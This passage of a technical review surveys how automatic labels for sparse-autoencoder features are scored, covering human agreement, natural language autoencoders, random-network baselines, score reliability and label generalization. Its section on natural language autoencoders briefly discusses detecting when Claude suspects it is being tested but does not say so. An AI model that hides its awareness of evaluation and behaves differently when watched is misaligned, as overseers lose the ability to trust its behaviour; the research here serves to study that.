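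People in this test applied existing labels and did not write their own. High agreement would show that they understand a given label in the same way, but they might have written quite different labels from the same examples. Researchers sometimes cite such results as evidence that automatic labels match human judgment, but this is true only of how people apply the labels.

### 97.3% agreement and a correlation of 0.74

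Jin and colleagues had three people each work through 30 features. For each feature, they read the explainer's 15 activating examples, wrote their own label, and used it to predict which of 15 new passages would activate the feature. GPT-5-mini predicted activations for the same passages using the automatic label. The people and the model gave the same answer 97.3% of the time, but the correlation between their scores for the features was only 0.74.

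| | Same prediction as GPT-5-mini | Different predictions, out of 450 | Correlation of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 97.8% | 10 | 0.74 |
| Annotator 2 | 96.7% | 15 | 0.63 |
| Annotator 3 | 97.6% | 11 | 0.86 |

Both results can be right because they measure different things. The 97.3% covers single predictions, most of which were probably easy. The correlation measures whether the person and the model found the same features easier or harder to predict, and it depends on how much the features' scores vary. In the paper's larger evaluation, the average score was between 0.88 and 0.92 for every kind of SAE, or only one or two mistakes in 15 predictions. If most features score 13, 14 or 15 out of 15, a single different answer can move a feature from the top of the ranking to the middle. Annotators 1 and 3 differed from GPT-5-mini almost equally often, but their correlations were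 0.74 and 0.86 because the differences fell in different places.

The 97.3% agreement is not corrected for chance. If about a third of the passages activated the feature, as in the example about round shapes, kappa would be about 0.94, which is still excellent. The lower correlation matters more to anyone using the scores to find the worst labels. With 15 predictions per feature, a score of 14 rather than 15 is weak evidence that a label is worse.

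The annotators and the explainer agreed on what their labels implied for these particular passages, but the study did not compare the labels themselves. Different labels can lead to the same predictions when the passages are easy. In the "stop" example, a person who wrote "the word 'stop'" and an explainer that wrote "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" would agree on every random passage. To measure whether they wrote similar labels, the researchers would have needed to compare the wording or test the labels on passages where they led to different predictions.

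### Naming the same thing but applying it differently

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested simulation on SAEs for image models. They divided each image into a grid of 16 patches and had one model write a caption for each patch. Gemma then read the captions alongside a feature's activity in each patch and wrote a label. To test the label, Gemma used it to predict the feature's activity in other images from their captions. When the researchers shuffled the captions, the correlation between predicted and actual activity dropped from 0.35 to about zero, so the predictions depended on what the captions described.

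Sixteen people did a similar task with the images themselves. They studied two features, described each in their own words, and predicted its activity in new images. Most named the features "branches" and "water", as Gemma did, but their predictions were much less consistent than the names they chose.

| Feature | Gemma's score | Average human score | Standard deviation between people |
|---|---|---|---|
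| branches | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| water | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.31 |

People who agree on a name can still disagree about where it applies. Two people may both write "water" but disagree about whether it includes wet sand or a reflection of the sky. The 16 participants also had to judge how active the feature was in each patch, which is harder than giving a yes-or-no answer. In six of the test images, the feature was not active at all. Seven participants recognised this in all or nearly all of the six, and they had written more detailed descriptions than the others. People seemed to agree partly because their short names left out the details on which they differed.

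Across the other 14 images, Gemma's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87, so the relationship could be weak or very strong. The images came from only two features, "branches" and "water". Both Gemma and the people did better on "water", so some of the correlation may exist only because that feature was easier. Branches and water are visible things with everyday names, and people would probably agree less on names for features that aren't.

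None of the three studies measures how often people and a model would write equivalent labels for a large sample of features. Lasy and colleagues gave people a label, Jin and colleagues compared only predictions, and Chiaburu and colleagues compared names for just two features. There is fairly good evidence that models can score labels in place of people, but little so far that they choose the same names.

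### Turning activations directly into text

Some newer methods do not show the explainer any activating examples. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) inserts a feature's direction into a language model's activations and trains the model's later layers to write the label. The trained model can label features it did not see in training, including features from other SAEs and, with a small adapter, from other language models. Working without examples avoids errors from poorly chosen ones, but a reader who doubts a label has to collect passages to check it against.

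*Natural language autoencoders* (NLAs) do not use features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) developed them at Anthropic and describe them in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives the activation vector from a single token and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, produces an estimate of the original vector from those paragraphs alone. The English text replaces the list of numbers that carries the information in an ordinary autoencoder.

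Training rewards accurate reconstruction, which the researchers measure as the share of variance explained:

```
variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions)
                         / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)
```

A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average activation. The researchers first trained both copies on another Claude model's summaries of the text leading up to each activation, which gave a value of about 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The reconstruction objective doesn't require the text to be readable or true. The early training on summaries and a penalty for drifting too far from their style keep it readable.

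The explanations have led to discoveries, including a flaw in the training data of Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA's explanations suggested that the model kept treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

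In another experiment, Claude was completing a rhyme about a hungry rabbit. The researchers took the written explanation of Claude's activations and changed "rabbit" and related words to fit a mouse instead. They then turned both versions back into activations and shifted Claude's activations in the direction of the difference. Claude ended the line with "mouse" or "house" only about half the time.

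The explanations also contain false details. Given a text about a historical dynasty, an NLA might name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that the general theme is usually right even when details are wrong, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the explanations for several neighbouring tokens. They recommend reading the explanations for themes and confirming important findings by other means. Anthropic's account for general readers, *Natural language autoencoders*, is worded less cautiously and includes a section on "what Claude thinks but doesn't say".

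### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (October 2026) argued in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that good reconstruction shows that a text contains enough information to pick out an activation, but not that it correctly describes what the activation does in the model.

The researchers imagine an explanation with two parts. The first names the apologetic words, such as "sorry", that trigger the activation, and the second claims that the activation's purpose is to break bad news gently. The first part may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If the second part adds nothing to the reconstruction, deleting it would not lower the score. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as far as the new words moved the reconstructed vector. A false claim would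 therefore score as well as a true one if its wording led to the same vector.

In the rabbit experiment, changing the explanation changed what the model wrote, which looks like an objection to this. Šekrst and Geld accept that the words matter. They answer that "mouse" led the reconstructor to produce a different activation, and that the researchers learned what this activation does by intervening and watching the model's behaviour, not from the reconstruction score. This seems right, and it fits Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own advice to check important findings independently.

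Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also removed individual claims from explanations and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Removing true claims did more damage than removing false ones, which suggests that reconstruction depends partly on whether the claims are true. But removing false claims related to the text did more damage than removing unrelated false ones. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that reconstruction depends on how close a claim is to the subject. The test covered only claims about the text the model had read, so it gives no information about claims such as "the model is deciding to soften bad news". The rate of false claims also stayed flat during training, although a score that strongly penalised falsehood should have reduced it.

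The disagreement matters most where no one can check the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use NLAs to detect when Claude suspects that it is being tested but does not mention it. The explanations refer to testing more often in evaluations than in ordinary use, and less often when the researchers make an evaluation more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that an activation that only encoded artificial wording or a benchmark's format would follow the same pattern. The NLAs evidently detect some difference between tests and ordinary use, but these experiments do not establish that Claude suspects it is being tested.

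Šekrst and Geld's argument is about what the score can show, and they do not measure how often NLA explanations are wrong about a model's reasoning. Their argument also applies in part to ordinary feature labels. A scorer given the label "words like 'sorry'" would probably pick out much the same passages as one given "words like 'sorry', which the model uses to soften bad news", so a high detection score is no evidence that the added reason is true.

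## Does a high score show that a label is right?

A label can get a high detection score by giving good predictions on a few test passages. That doesn't establish that the model has learned the concept in the label, or that the label singles out this feature among thousands, although people often take the score as evidence of one or the other. The score can also change a good deal when someone repeats the test.

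### Good scores from untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with random weights. This is a null model like the randomly filled clusters of Twitter biographies, except that here the network is meaningless and the method for finding groups is the usual one. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

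- the ordinary trained model
- the model at step 0, with the random weights it had before training
- a model whose weights were all random numbers with the same average and spread as the trained weights
- the same, but with the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input) left in place
- a control, in which the trained model received noise as input, with a fresh random vector each time a token occurred

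Meta's Llama 3.1 70B labeled 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels, mainly by fuzzing. The score was the probability that the model would rate a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing would give 0.5.

For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, and detection gave similar results. Only the control was close to chance. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models, and Heap and colleagues note that an earlier study of one-layer networks also found a clear difference. The result therefore depends on the model, but it holds for the larger models in the family, which are closer to the ones people want to interpret.

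The control shows that the explainer and scorer can't get a good score from just any activations. In the random models, the word "papers" still starts from the same vector each time it occurs, and each layer transforms that vector with the same weights, so the resulting activations are similar across occurrences and an SAE can find them. In the control, two occurrences of "papers" start from unrelated vectors.

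A random layer can also preserve more than single words. Suppose that z lists the few concepts present in a passage, and a matrix D mixes them into one vector x. Multiplying x by random weights W gives:

```
x   = D z
W x = (W D) z
```

The same few concepts are still there, but a different matrix mixes them. Real networks do more than multiply matrices, but in toy experiments with small random networks, Heap and colleagues found that this structure largely survived and may even have become sharper. They leave open whether the survival or the sharpening explains their main result.

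The best reply is that the random models' features are of a different kind. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, using entropy:

```
entropy = − Σ p(token) × log2 p(token)
```

Here p(token) is the token's share of the feature's total activity in its strongest examples. A feature active only on "papers" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one whose activity is divided equally among eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things, but stayed low in the random models. The random models' labels scored worse the more tokens a feature covered, whereas some features of the trained models covered many tokens and still had labels that scored well.

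Single-word features are the easiest kind to label, because "active on this word" is a simple prediction to test. In an average score, such a feature counts as much as one that tracks an idea across many wordings. The label "the word 'papers'" would be true of the random model's feature, but it would show only that the text contains that word, not that the model had learned anything about it.

The published examples suggest that some of these labels were false. One step-0 feature was active on "papers" in a passage about sandpaper and in another about driving documents, but its label describes written documents such as academic papers. A feature from a fully random model was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but Llama labeled it as nouns for people or entities that possess or have authority over something. A better explainer would probably have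 noticed the repeated word, which would have raised the random models' scores.

Heap and colleagues allow that SAEs may learn something from trained models. They recommend comparing scores with those from a random network and developing a measure of how abstract features are. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (Lin, Sondhi and Qi, 2026) proposes a measure that needs neither labels nor a language model as judge. When one feature that depends on context was paired with one that responds to particular tokens, the contextual feature scored higher in 73% to 84% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper also applies the measure to features used to block jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Most of the effective features responded to position in the text rather than to harmful intent, so it would have been wrong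 to label them "harmful intent" because they helped to block harmful requests.

### Random parts in a trained network

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and randomized part of the SAE instead. In one version, each feature's direction stayed at its random starting value. In another, the directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their starting values. In a third, the weights that determine where each feature is active stayed random, and the SAE learned only the activity thresholds and the directions. Labels for these restricted SAEs scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

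Some of this is to be expected, because a label describes the texts on which a feature is active, and an SAE with fixed directions can still learn which texts those are. The limit of 0.8 is also fairly loose. A direction that stays within it can still have a similarity of about 0.6 to almost any target, whereas two random directions in Gemma-2-2B, the study's main model, typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

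Results from SAEs that use random weights to decide where a feature is active are harder to explain away. But those weights still act on a trained model's activations, and most random directions in BERT also showed patterns in their top sentences. A label for such a feature may accurately describe something the model represents without being evidence that the SAE has found one of the model's own units.

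An easy test also lets more random directions through. *SAE-Audit* (2026), a study of clinical-trial prediction, compared SAE features with random directions in the same layer of a trained model. When the task was to predict whether a trial would be completed, 46% of the SAE features and 20% of the random directions passed a standard test of interpretability. On a harder test, 25% and 4% passed, so the random directions' pass rate fell from almost half that of the SAE features to about a sixth.

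*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports a similar comparison for image models. One score, meant to measure whether a feature has a single meaning, changed little when an untrained SAE or random activations replaced the trained SAE. Matching features to people's annotations of the images did separate trained SAEs from both. That method requires suitably annotated images, and nobody has equivalent annotations for most of what a language model might represent.

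### Scoring the same feature again

A score can also depend on details of the test. In July 2026, researchers at ETH Zürich measured how much by scoring the same features repeatedly. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, used SAEs for Pythia-160M and for Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model, and changed one part of the procedure at a time:

- the corpus, or collection of text, with a choice of two general web collections, Wikipedia and computer code
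- the random draw of ten examples from the 100 passages that activated the feature most, with five draws per feature
- the explainer, either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini
- the wording of the label, with the original and three paraphrases

Gemini Flash did all the scoring. To summarise the results, they used the *intraclass correlation* (ICC), as Miller and Alexander did for their reviewers' ratings, but with features in place of clusters:

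```
ICC = variance between features
      / (variance between features + variance within features)
```

Variance within features is how much one feature's score changes when someone repeats the test. An ICC near 1 means the features' scores stay nearly the same across repeats, and values below 0.5 conventionally count as poor. An invented example with three features and two draws shows why the average score can't replace the ICC.

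| | Steady | Reshuffled | Nearly equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 0.90, then 0.88 | 0.90, then 0.50 | 0.62, then 0.60 |
| Feature B | 0.70, then 0.72 | 0.70, then 0.90 | 0.61, then 0.62 |
| Feature C | 0.50, then 0.50 | 0.50, then 0.70 | 0.60, then 0.61 |
| Average | 0.70, then 0.70 | 0.70, then 0.70 | 0.61, then 0.61 |
| ICC | nearly 1 | −0.33 | −0.33 |

The averages don't change in any column. In the "reshuffled" column, the best feature becomes the worst, but gains and losses cancel out in the average. The estimated ICC is negative because two scores for the same feature differ more than scores for different features do. In the "nearly equal" column, no score changes by more than 0.02, but the ICC is just as low because the features differ so little that even these changes reorder them.

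In the actual study, a new draw of examples was far more disruptive than new wording.

| What changed | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Random draw | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Explainer | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Wording of the label | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

Pythia's average detection score stayed between 0.611 and 0.629 across the five draws, but the highest-scoring features changed. The overlap figures imply that, on average, less than one of the ten best features in one draw was also among the ten best in another, which is little better than chance. After a change of wording, about nine of the ten remained. Someone who picks the ten best-labeled features for closer study would therefore get an almost entirely different set from another draw.

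The detection values are low partly because the features' scores were so similar. In the draw experiment on Pythia, the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.05. Each score came from yes-or-no answers on ten active and ten inactive passages, so changing one answer moves it by 0.05, and a typical feature was about one answer away from the average. Many features must also have tied, so which ones made the top ten was partly arbitrary.

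The scores in the wording experiment were about twice as spread out as those in the draw experiment. If the features in the draw experiment had differed that much, and each feature's score had varied no more between draws than it did, the ICC would have been about 0.8 instead of 0.18. So the 0.18 shows that a single draw can't rank these features, but not that their detection scores vary widely between draws.

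Pythia's average simulation score was 0.52 in one draw and −0.12 in another. With more than 200 features, luck in choosing each feature's examples should change the average by only a few hundredths, so something that affected most features at once must have differed between the draws. A shared shift like this lowers the ICC even if the ranking stays the same, but the ranking changed too, since the top tens overlapped no more than expected by chance.

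A score can change even when the label barely does. For one Pythia feature, the explainer wrote almost the same label in all five draws, and the detection score was 0.65 every time, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the noise came from the test passages. Across all the features, labels from different draws had an average similarity of 0.89, where 1 means identical. That is encouraging, although such measures often give quite high values to sentences that merely resemble each other.

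The low values for a new corpus can instead reflect a feature's specialisation. A feature that responds to legal language, for example, should have a different score on computer code. But van der Ben and colleagues also found unstable scores between the two web collections, where specialisation is a less convincing explanation.

Fuzzing scores also depended heavily on how someone phrased the same idea, with ICCs of only 0.24 and 0.27 when the wording changed. Heap and colleagues relied mainly on fuzzing, but they compared averages over 100 features and checked the result with detection, which makes their conclusion less vulnerable than a single feature's score.

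The kind of SAE accounted for 3% or less of the variation in seven of the eight combinations of score and model, and for 15% in the eighth. Corpus, draw, explainer and wording accounted for the rest. The exact percentages depend on the options in the experiment, and including a corpus of computer code was bound to increase the share for corpus. Still, if two papers use different text and examples, a small difference in their scores is poor evidence that one SAE has more interpretable features than the other.

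Averaging scores over several draws makes them more reliable. By the standard formula for averaged measurements, detection scores would need about 14 draws for Pythia and about 40 for Apertus to reach an ICC of 0.75, which is conventionally considered good. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend only that researchers run several draws and report how well the scores agree. They tested the reliability of the scores but not their validity.

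### One label for 101 features

A label can be true of a feature and score well every time, yet also be true of many other features. McCann calls this *descriptive collision* in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026). It is the reverse of the more familiar problem of one feature having several meanings.

McCann analysed labels that experts had written for 722 SAE features from Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared theirs with at least one other feature. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 features, "plural animate nouns" covered 36, and "promotes singular verbs" covered 25. The average label covered about three features, but most features have common labels, so the label of a randomly chosen feature covers more than 20 features on average, based on the published counts.

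To measure how far a label narrows down the choice, McCann counts bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the number of candidates. Finding one feature among N equally likely ones takes log2(N) bits, and if n features share its label, reading the label leaves log2(n) bits still to find:

```
information in the labels = log2(N) − Σ (n/N) × log2(n)
```

The sum runs over all the different labels. For these features, the calculation goes as follows:

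1. Without a label, finding one of 722 features takes log2(722) = 9.50 bits.
2. The label "plural nouns" leaves 101 candidates, or 6.66 bits. It covers 14% of the features, so it adds 0.93 bits to the average that remains.
3. A label that belongs to only one feature leaves 0 bits.
4. Adding up all 235 labels gives an average of 2.85 bits remaining.
5. The labels therefore supply 9.50 − 2.85 = 6.65 bits, or 70% of what a reader would need to identify the feature.

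The missing 2.85 bits correspond to a choice between about seven equally likely features.

A detection test doesn't reveal this, because it scores one feature at a time. Suppose one feature is active on apologies in customer-service emails and another on apologies in novels, and both are labeled "apologies". If the inactive passages are chosen at random, both labels could get a perfect score, as "the word 'stop'" did, although a reader couldn't use them to tell the two features apart.

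McCann proves a narrower version of this point. If two features have the same label and are active on exactly the same test passages, any score that depends only on the label and the activity must be the same for both. This assumption is strict. If two features are active on exactly the same passages everywhere, no description of those passages could distinguish them. In practice, the problem is features that overlap without being identical, and a detection test with close counterexamples could reveal some of them.

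*Discrimination scoring*, McCann's proposed remedy, compares each feature with its nearest neighbours directly:

1. Find the features that are most often active on the same passages as the feature with the label, for example the eight closest.
2. For each neighbour, choose several pairs of passages. In each pair, one passage activates the labeled feature but not the neighbour, and the other does the reverse.
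3. Give a language model the label and ask how likely each passage is to activate the labeled feature.
4. The score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the higher probability to the right passage.

If an email and a novel both contain apologies, the label "apologies" gives the model no reason to prefer either, so the score should be about 0.5. The label "apologies in customer-service emails" should score close to 1. Ties must count as half a correct answer. McCann's formula counts only strictly higher probabilities, so a model that gave both passages the same probability would score 0 instead of 0.5.

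Unlike EleutherAI's harder detection test, discrimination scoring leaves out passages that activate both features. McCann estimates that it takes about 32 times as much compute as ordinary detection scoring when it uses eight neighbours and four pairs for each. McCann did not test it on real features.

A proposal that takes less compute divides each detection score by the number of features with the same label. This would reduce a score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" to less than 0.01, although the label would be just as accurate. An explainer could also avoid the penalty by writing "nouns in the plural" for one of the features, which would add no information.

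### Is the problem as common as 82.1% suggests?

The figure probably overstates how often labels would coincide in a random sample of features. The 722 features come from Sparse Feature Circuits, which studied how models handle grammatical tasks such as matching a verb to its subject. Features relevant to those tasks will have labels about plurals and verbs. The total is also unexplained. The two models' counts, 470 and 277, add up to 747, and removing the one duplicate that McCann mentions would leave 746, not 722.

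Readers often know a feature's location as well as its label. The 101 "plural nouns" features come from 18 places, each a layer and component of one of the two models. If they were spread evenly, knowing the place would narrow the candidates from 101 to five or six. But knowing the place isn't always enough, since ten features in a single place have the label "she". A model may also represent the same information in several layers, in which case repeating the label is accurate.

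Some of the experts also wrote notes with details that the labels leave out. Their notes on the "plural nouns" features include "algebra contexts", "multiple languages" and "scientific and coding contexts". Only 70 of the 722 features have such notes, but readers could use them to tell some of the features apart, and anyone who keeps only the short label loses them.

On the other hand, McCann counted only identical labels. "Promotes plural verbs", "predicts plural verbs" and "promotes plural verb forms" count as three labels, although they mean nearly the same thing and together cover 41 features. A complete SAE also has far more features than this sample, so the number that fit "plural nouns" could be much larger. Larger SAEs can add to the problem by splitting one concept among more features. In an example from *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), a single "San Francisco"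 feature in an SAE with one million features became two in an SAE with four million and eleven in one with 34 million.

McCann expects more collisions among labels written by language models, but did not measure them. There might well be fewer if only identical labels count as collisions. Language models often write a full sentence where these experts wrote three words on average, and two long sentences rarely match exactly even when they mean the same thing. A fair comparison would have to judge meaning, which raises the same difficulties as comparing names that people write freely.

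More specific labels can help. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained an explainer to prefer labels that lead another model to write text that activates the feature. For one Gemma-2-9B feature, the existing label described web development code and programming instructions in general, and text written from it didn't activate the feature at all. The new label named the programming language Dart and some of its components, and text written from it activated the feature strongly. The new label probably fits far fewer other features than the old one did.

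A more detailed label doesn't guarantee that it distinguishes the feature, however. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* examined five coffee features from a single SAE, each with its own description. The researchers chose words to fit each description and expected each feature to respond most strongly to its own group of words. But the features responded to all kinds of coffee-related words, and the researchers could not tell the features apart this way. Counting identical labels would have missed this problem because the five labels were all different, even though they identified the features no better than "coffee" would have.

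## Does a label hold beyond the examples it was written from?

Whoever labels a feature has usually seen at most a few dozen passages, but readers apply the label to everything the model might process. The label is therefore a prediction about unseen cases, and it can be wrong in three ways. Suppose an explainer reads 15 English apologies and labels the feature "apologies".

- The feature may be inactive where the label implies activity, for example on an apology in Spanish.
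- The feature may be active where the label implies nothing of the kind, for example on "unfortunately" in a weather report.
- Changing the feature may not have the effect that the label implies. Someone who sets it to zero may find that the model apologises as often as before.

Which error matters depends on the use. Someone who monitors conversations needs the feature to be active in the right places, and someone who wants to stop a behaviour needs it to have the right effect. Detection scores measure only where the feature is active, and often only on easy passages.

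### Testing a label against its own meaning

In an early test, described in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues examined 300 neurons in GPT-2 XL whose labels from OpenAI had scored at least 0.8 out of 1. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and wrote a sentence containing each. The researchers also searched a large corpus for text that activated each neuron, and had GPT-3.5 decide whether that text fitted the label.

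Average precision was 0.64, so a typical neuron was inactive on about a third of the phrases its label covered. Average recall was 0.50, so half of the text on which it was active did not fit the label. The neuron labeled "days of the week" was active in a sentence about Wednesday but not in one about Thursday, and it was active in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence. These averages count rare phrases as heavily as common ones, so missing "magenta" lowers a neuron's score as much as missing "red", although missing "red" would affect far more text.

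As with "the word 'stop'", a label that is too broad can score well when the inactive test passages are random, and Huang and colleagues show how to calculate the risk. Suppose that a neuron is active only on "2000" and its label is "years 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's test used five passages with the strongest activity and five random ones. If one passage in a thousand mentions 2001, the chance that at least one of the five random passages does is:

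```
1 − (1 − 0.001)^5 ≈ 0.005
```

So the label could get a perfect score about 199 times out of 200, even though it is wrong about one of the two years it names.

Some labels are also too vague to be clearly wrong. More than 30% of OpenAI's labels contained the phrase "related to". A label like "mentions of pizza and related food items" may or may not cover lasagne. The researchers left ambiguous sentences out of their test, which was a fair way to score the labels, but someone who uses a label later still has to guess what it covers.

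The researchers tested the neurons' effects by swapping their activity between prompts. In their illustration, a model completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If some neurons carry the year, giving them the values they have for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. On most of the actual tasks, which included naming a country's capital and putting a verb in the right tense, neurons chosen by their labels had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. Neurons chosen because their activity followed the relevant words had much larger effects, so the information was in the network but the labels were a poor guide to its location.

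Neurons are hard to label because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Researchers developed SAEs partly to address this problem, so we might expect labels for SAE features to generalize better.

### One sentence in two alphabets

People write Serbian in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a simple program can convert one into the other without changing a word. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, used this to test whether a feature with a label about meaning follows that meaning when only the letters change. The study went as follows:

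1. Karne took 300 sentences from news, educational and travel texts, in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote paraphrases, which native speakers checked and corrected.
2. Google's Gemma-3-27B read each version, and Karne recorded which SAE features were active at the last token.
3. For each sentence, Karne kept the features that were active on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase. Those two versions share a meaning but differ in language, alphabet and wording.
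4. Of these features, Karne kept the ones whose automatic label described content, such as "musical instruments", and dropped labels about spelling, grammar or a particular language.
5. If one of the remaining features was inactive on another version of the same sentence, that counted as a miss.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic | Cyrillic misses ÷ Latin misses |
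|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 1.02 |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 1.11 |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 1.17 |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 1.35 |

At layer 53, the features missed 30.1% of the Serbian versions on average, about four times the rate for English paraphrases and twice the rate for Russian originals. The results were similar with labels from Claude Sonnet and from a smaller Gemini model.

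Karne warns that the differences between languages are upper bounds. A feature entered the sample because it was active on one English and one Russian version of the sentence, so the selection gave other English and Russian versions an advantage over Serbian ones. The comparison between Serbian's two alphabets avoids this problem because no Serbian text was used in the selection. The last column is therefore the study's best evidence, though its ratios are much smaller than four. At layer 53, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.23 to 1.48.

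The features still captured most of the meaning in Serbian. At layer 53, they were inactive 34.6% of the time on Serbian in Cyrillic, compared with about 95% on unrelated sentences.

Some of the misses may be sentences where the labeled concept was absent. Karne read a sample of 60 and found that 92% of the labels fitted the feature's strongest examples at least partly, but that the concept in the label was present in only 58% of the missed sentences. For example, a feature labeled "emergency preparedness" was active on the English and Russian versions of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands, but inactive on the Cyrillic one. On a strict reading of the label, the Cyrillic result was correct and the other two were errors. The miss rate therefore includes both features that should have been active and features that were correctly inactive. Karne did this check alone and could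 see which alphabet each miss came from, so the 58% is a rough figure.

Recording only the last token can also miss a feature's activity earlier in the text. A feature labeled "mice" was inactive on the last token of the Cyrillic version of a sentence about diabetic mice, but it may have been active earlier, on the word for mice. In that case, someone monitoring the whole text would detect it.

Karne suggests that features work best on the kinds of text that were common in the model's training data. English makes up 40% to 45% of the pages in a large public collection of web text, Russian 6% to 7%, and Serbian less than 0.3%, and the miss rate is lowest in English and highest in Serbian. Three languages are too few to establish the cause. Whatever the cause, a reader can't tell from the label "Olympic athletes" that it holds better in English. The BERT neuron whose meaning seemed to change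 with the collection of text presents the same problem.

### Words that accompany reasoning

Several research groups have looked for "reasoning features" by comparing a model's activity on step-by-step solutions with its activity on ordinary text. But these solutions also contain a lot of "wait", "let's" and "therefore", so a feature that is active on "wait" would stand out in the comparison even if it had nothing else to do with reasoning.

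Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, a paper for the ICML machine-learning conference, argue that SAEs may even favour such words. They describe the activations for a piece of reasoning as a fixed cue plus content that varies from case to case:

```
h = a·v + b·g
```

Here v is the direction of the cue, with strength a, and g is the content, with strength b, spread over many other directions. In this simple model, the penalty on feature activity subtracts a fixed amount from the strength of every direction and sets any strength below that amount to zero. Suppose the cue and the content each have a total strength of 1, and the content is spread over 100 directions, so that each typically has a strength of about 0.1. If the penalty subtracts 0.3, the cue's strength falls to 0.7 and only about three in a thousand of the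 content directions stay above zero, so almost all that remains is the "wait" cue.

A real SAE learns its own directions and might learn one for a common type of reasoning step. Ma and colleagues offer the calculation as a reason to run experiments, not as proof of what SAEs do.

The experiments covered 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset. Each tested the 100 features that differed most between reasoning and ordinary text. When a few of the words on which each feature was most active were inserted into ordinary text, between 45% and 90% of the features became measurably more active.

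That range includes small effects, and Ma and colleagues tried several ways of inserting the words and kept the strongest result for each feature. In the 14 combinations that used Gemma 3 and DeepSeek models, the inserted words alone had a large effect (at least 0.8 standard deviations) on the activation of an average of 44% of the supposed reasoning features and a negligible effect on 26%.

The features that did not react went through a harder test. Google's Gemini 3 Pro guessed what a feature responded to, then wrote text that contained no reasoning but should activate it. It also reworded passages of real reasoning so that they kept their meaning but no longer activated the feature. It had up to ten rounds for each feature. None of the 248 features tested this way qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

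None of the 248 features met the standard, but it is a strict one. A feature could be a useful sign of reasoning and still have a few exceptions, and a capable model with ten attempts may find exceptions to almost any label. Running the same search on features with simple topics, such as coffee, would help show how much of the result is specific to reasoning. The models were also reading finished solutions, so the experiment tests whether features detect text that contains reasoning. A feature that does this badly might still play a part when the model works out its own answer.

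In a small supplementary test, Ma and colleagues strongly amplified each of the top three features in Gemma-3-12B. On GPQA, a science test with four options per question, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. They call the changes in this experiment minimal in their abstract, but the first two drops are large. Because 13.6% is below the 25% expected from guessing, the amplification probably disrupted the model's answers in general. The test is therefore weak evidence about reasoning either way, and Ma and colleagues don't treat it as reliable. They also leave open the possibility that reasoning is spread over many features, none of which could be called a reasoning feature on its own.

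### Looking for lies in a game

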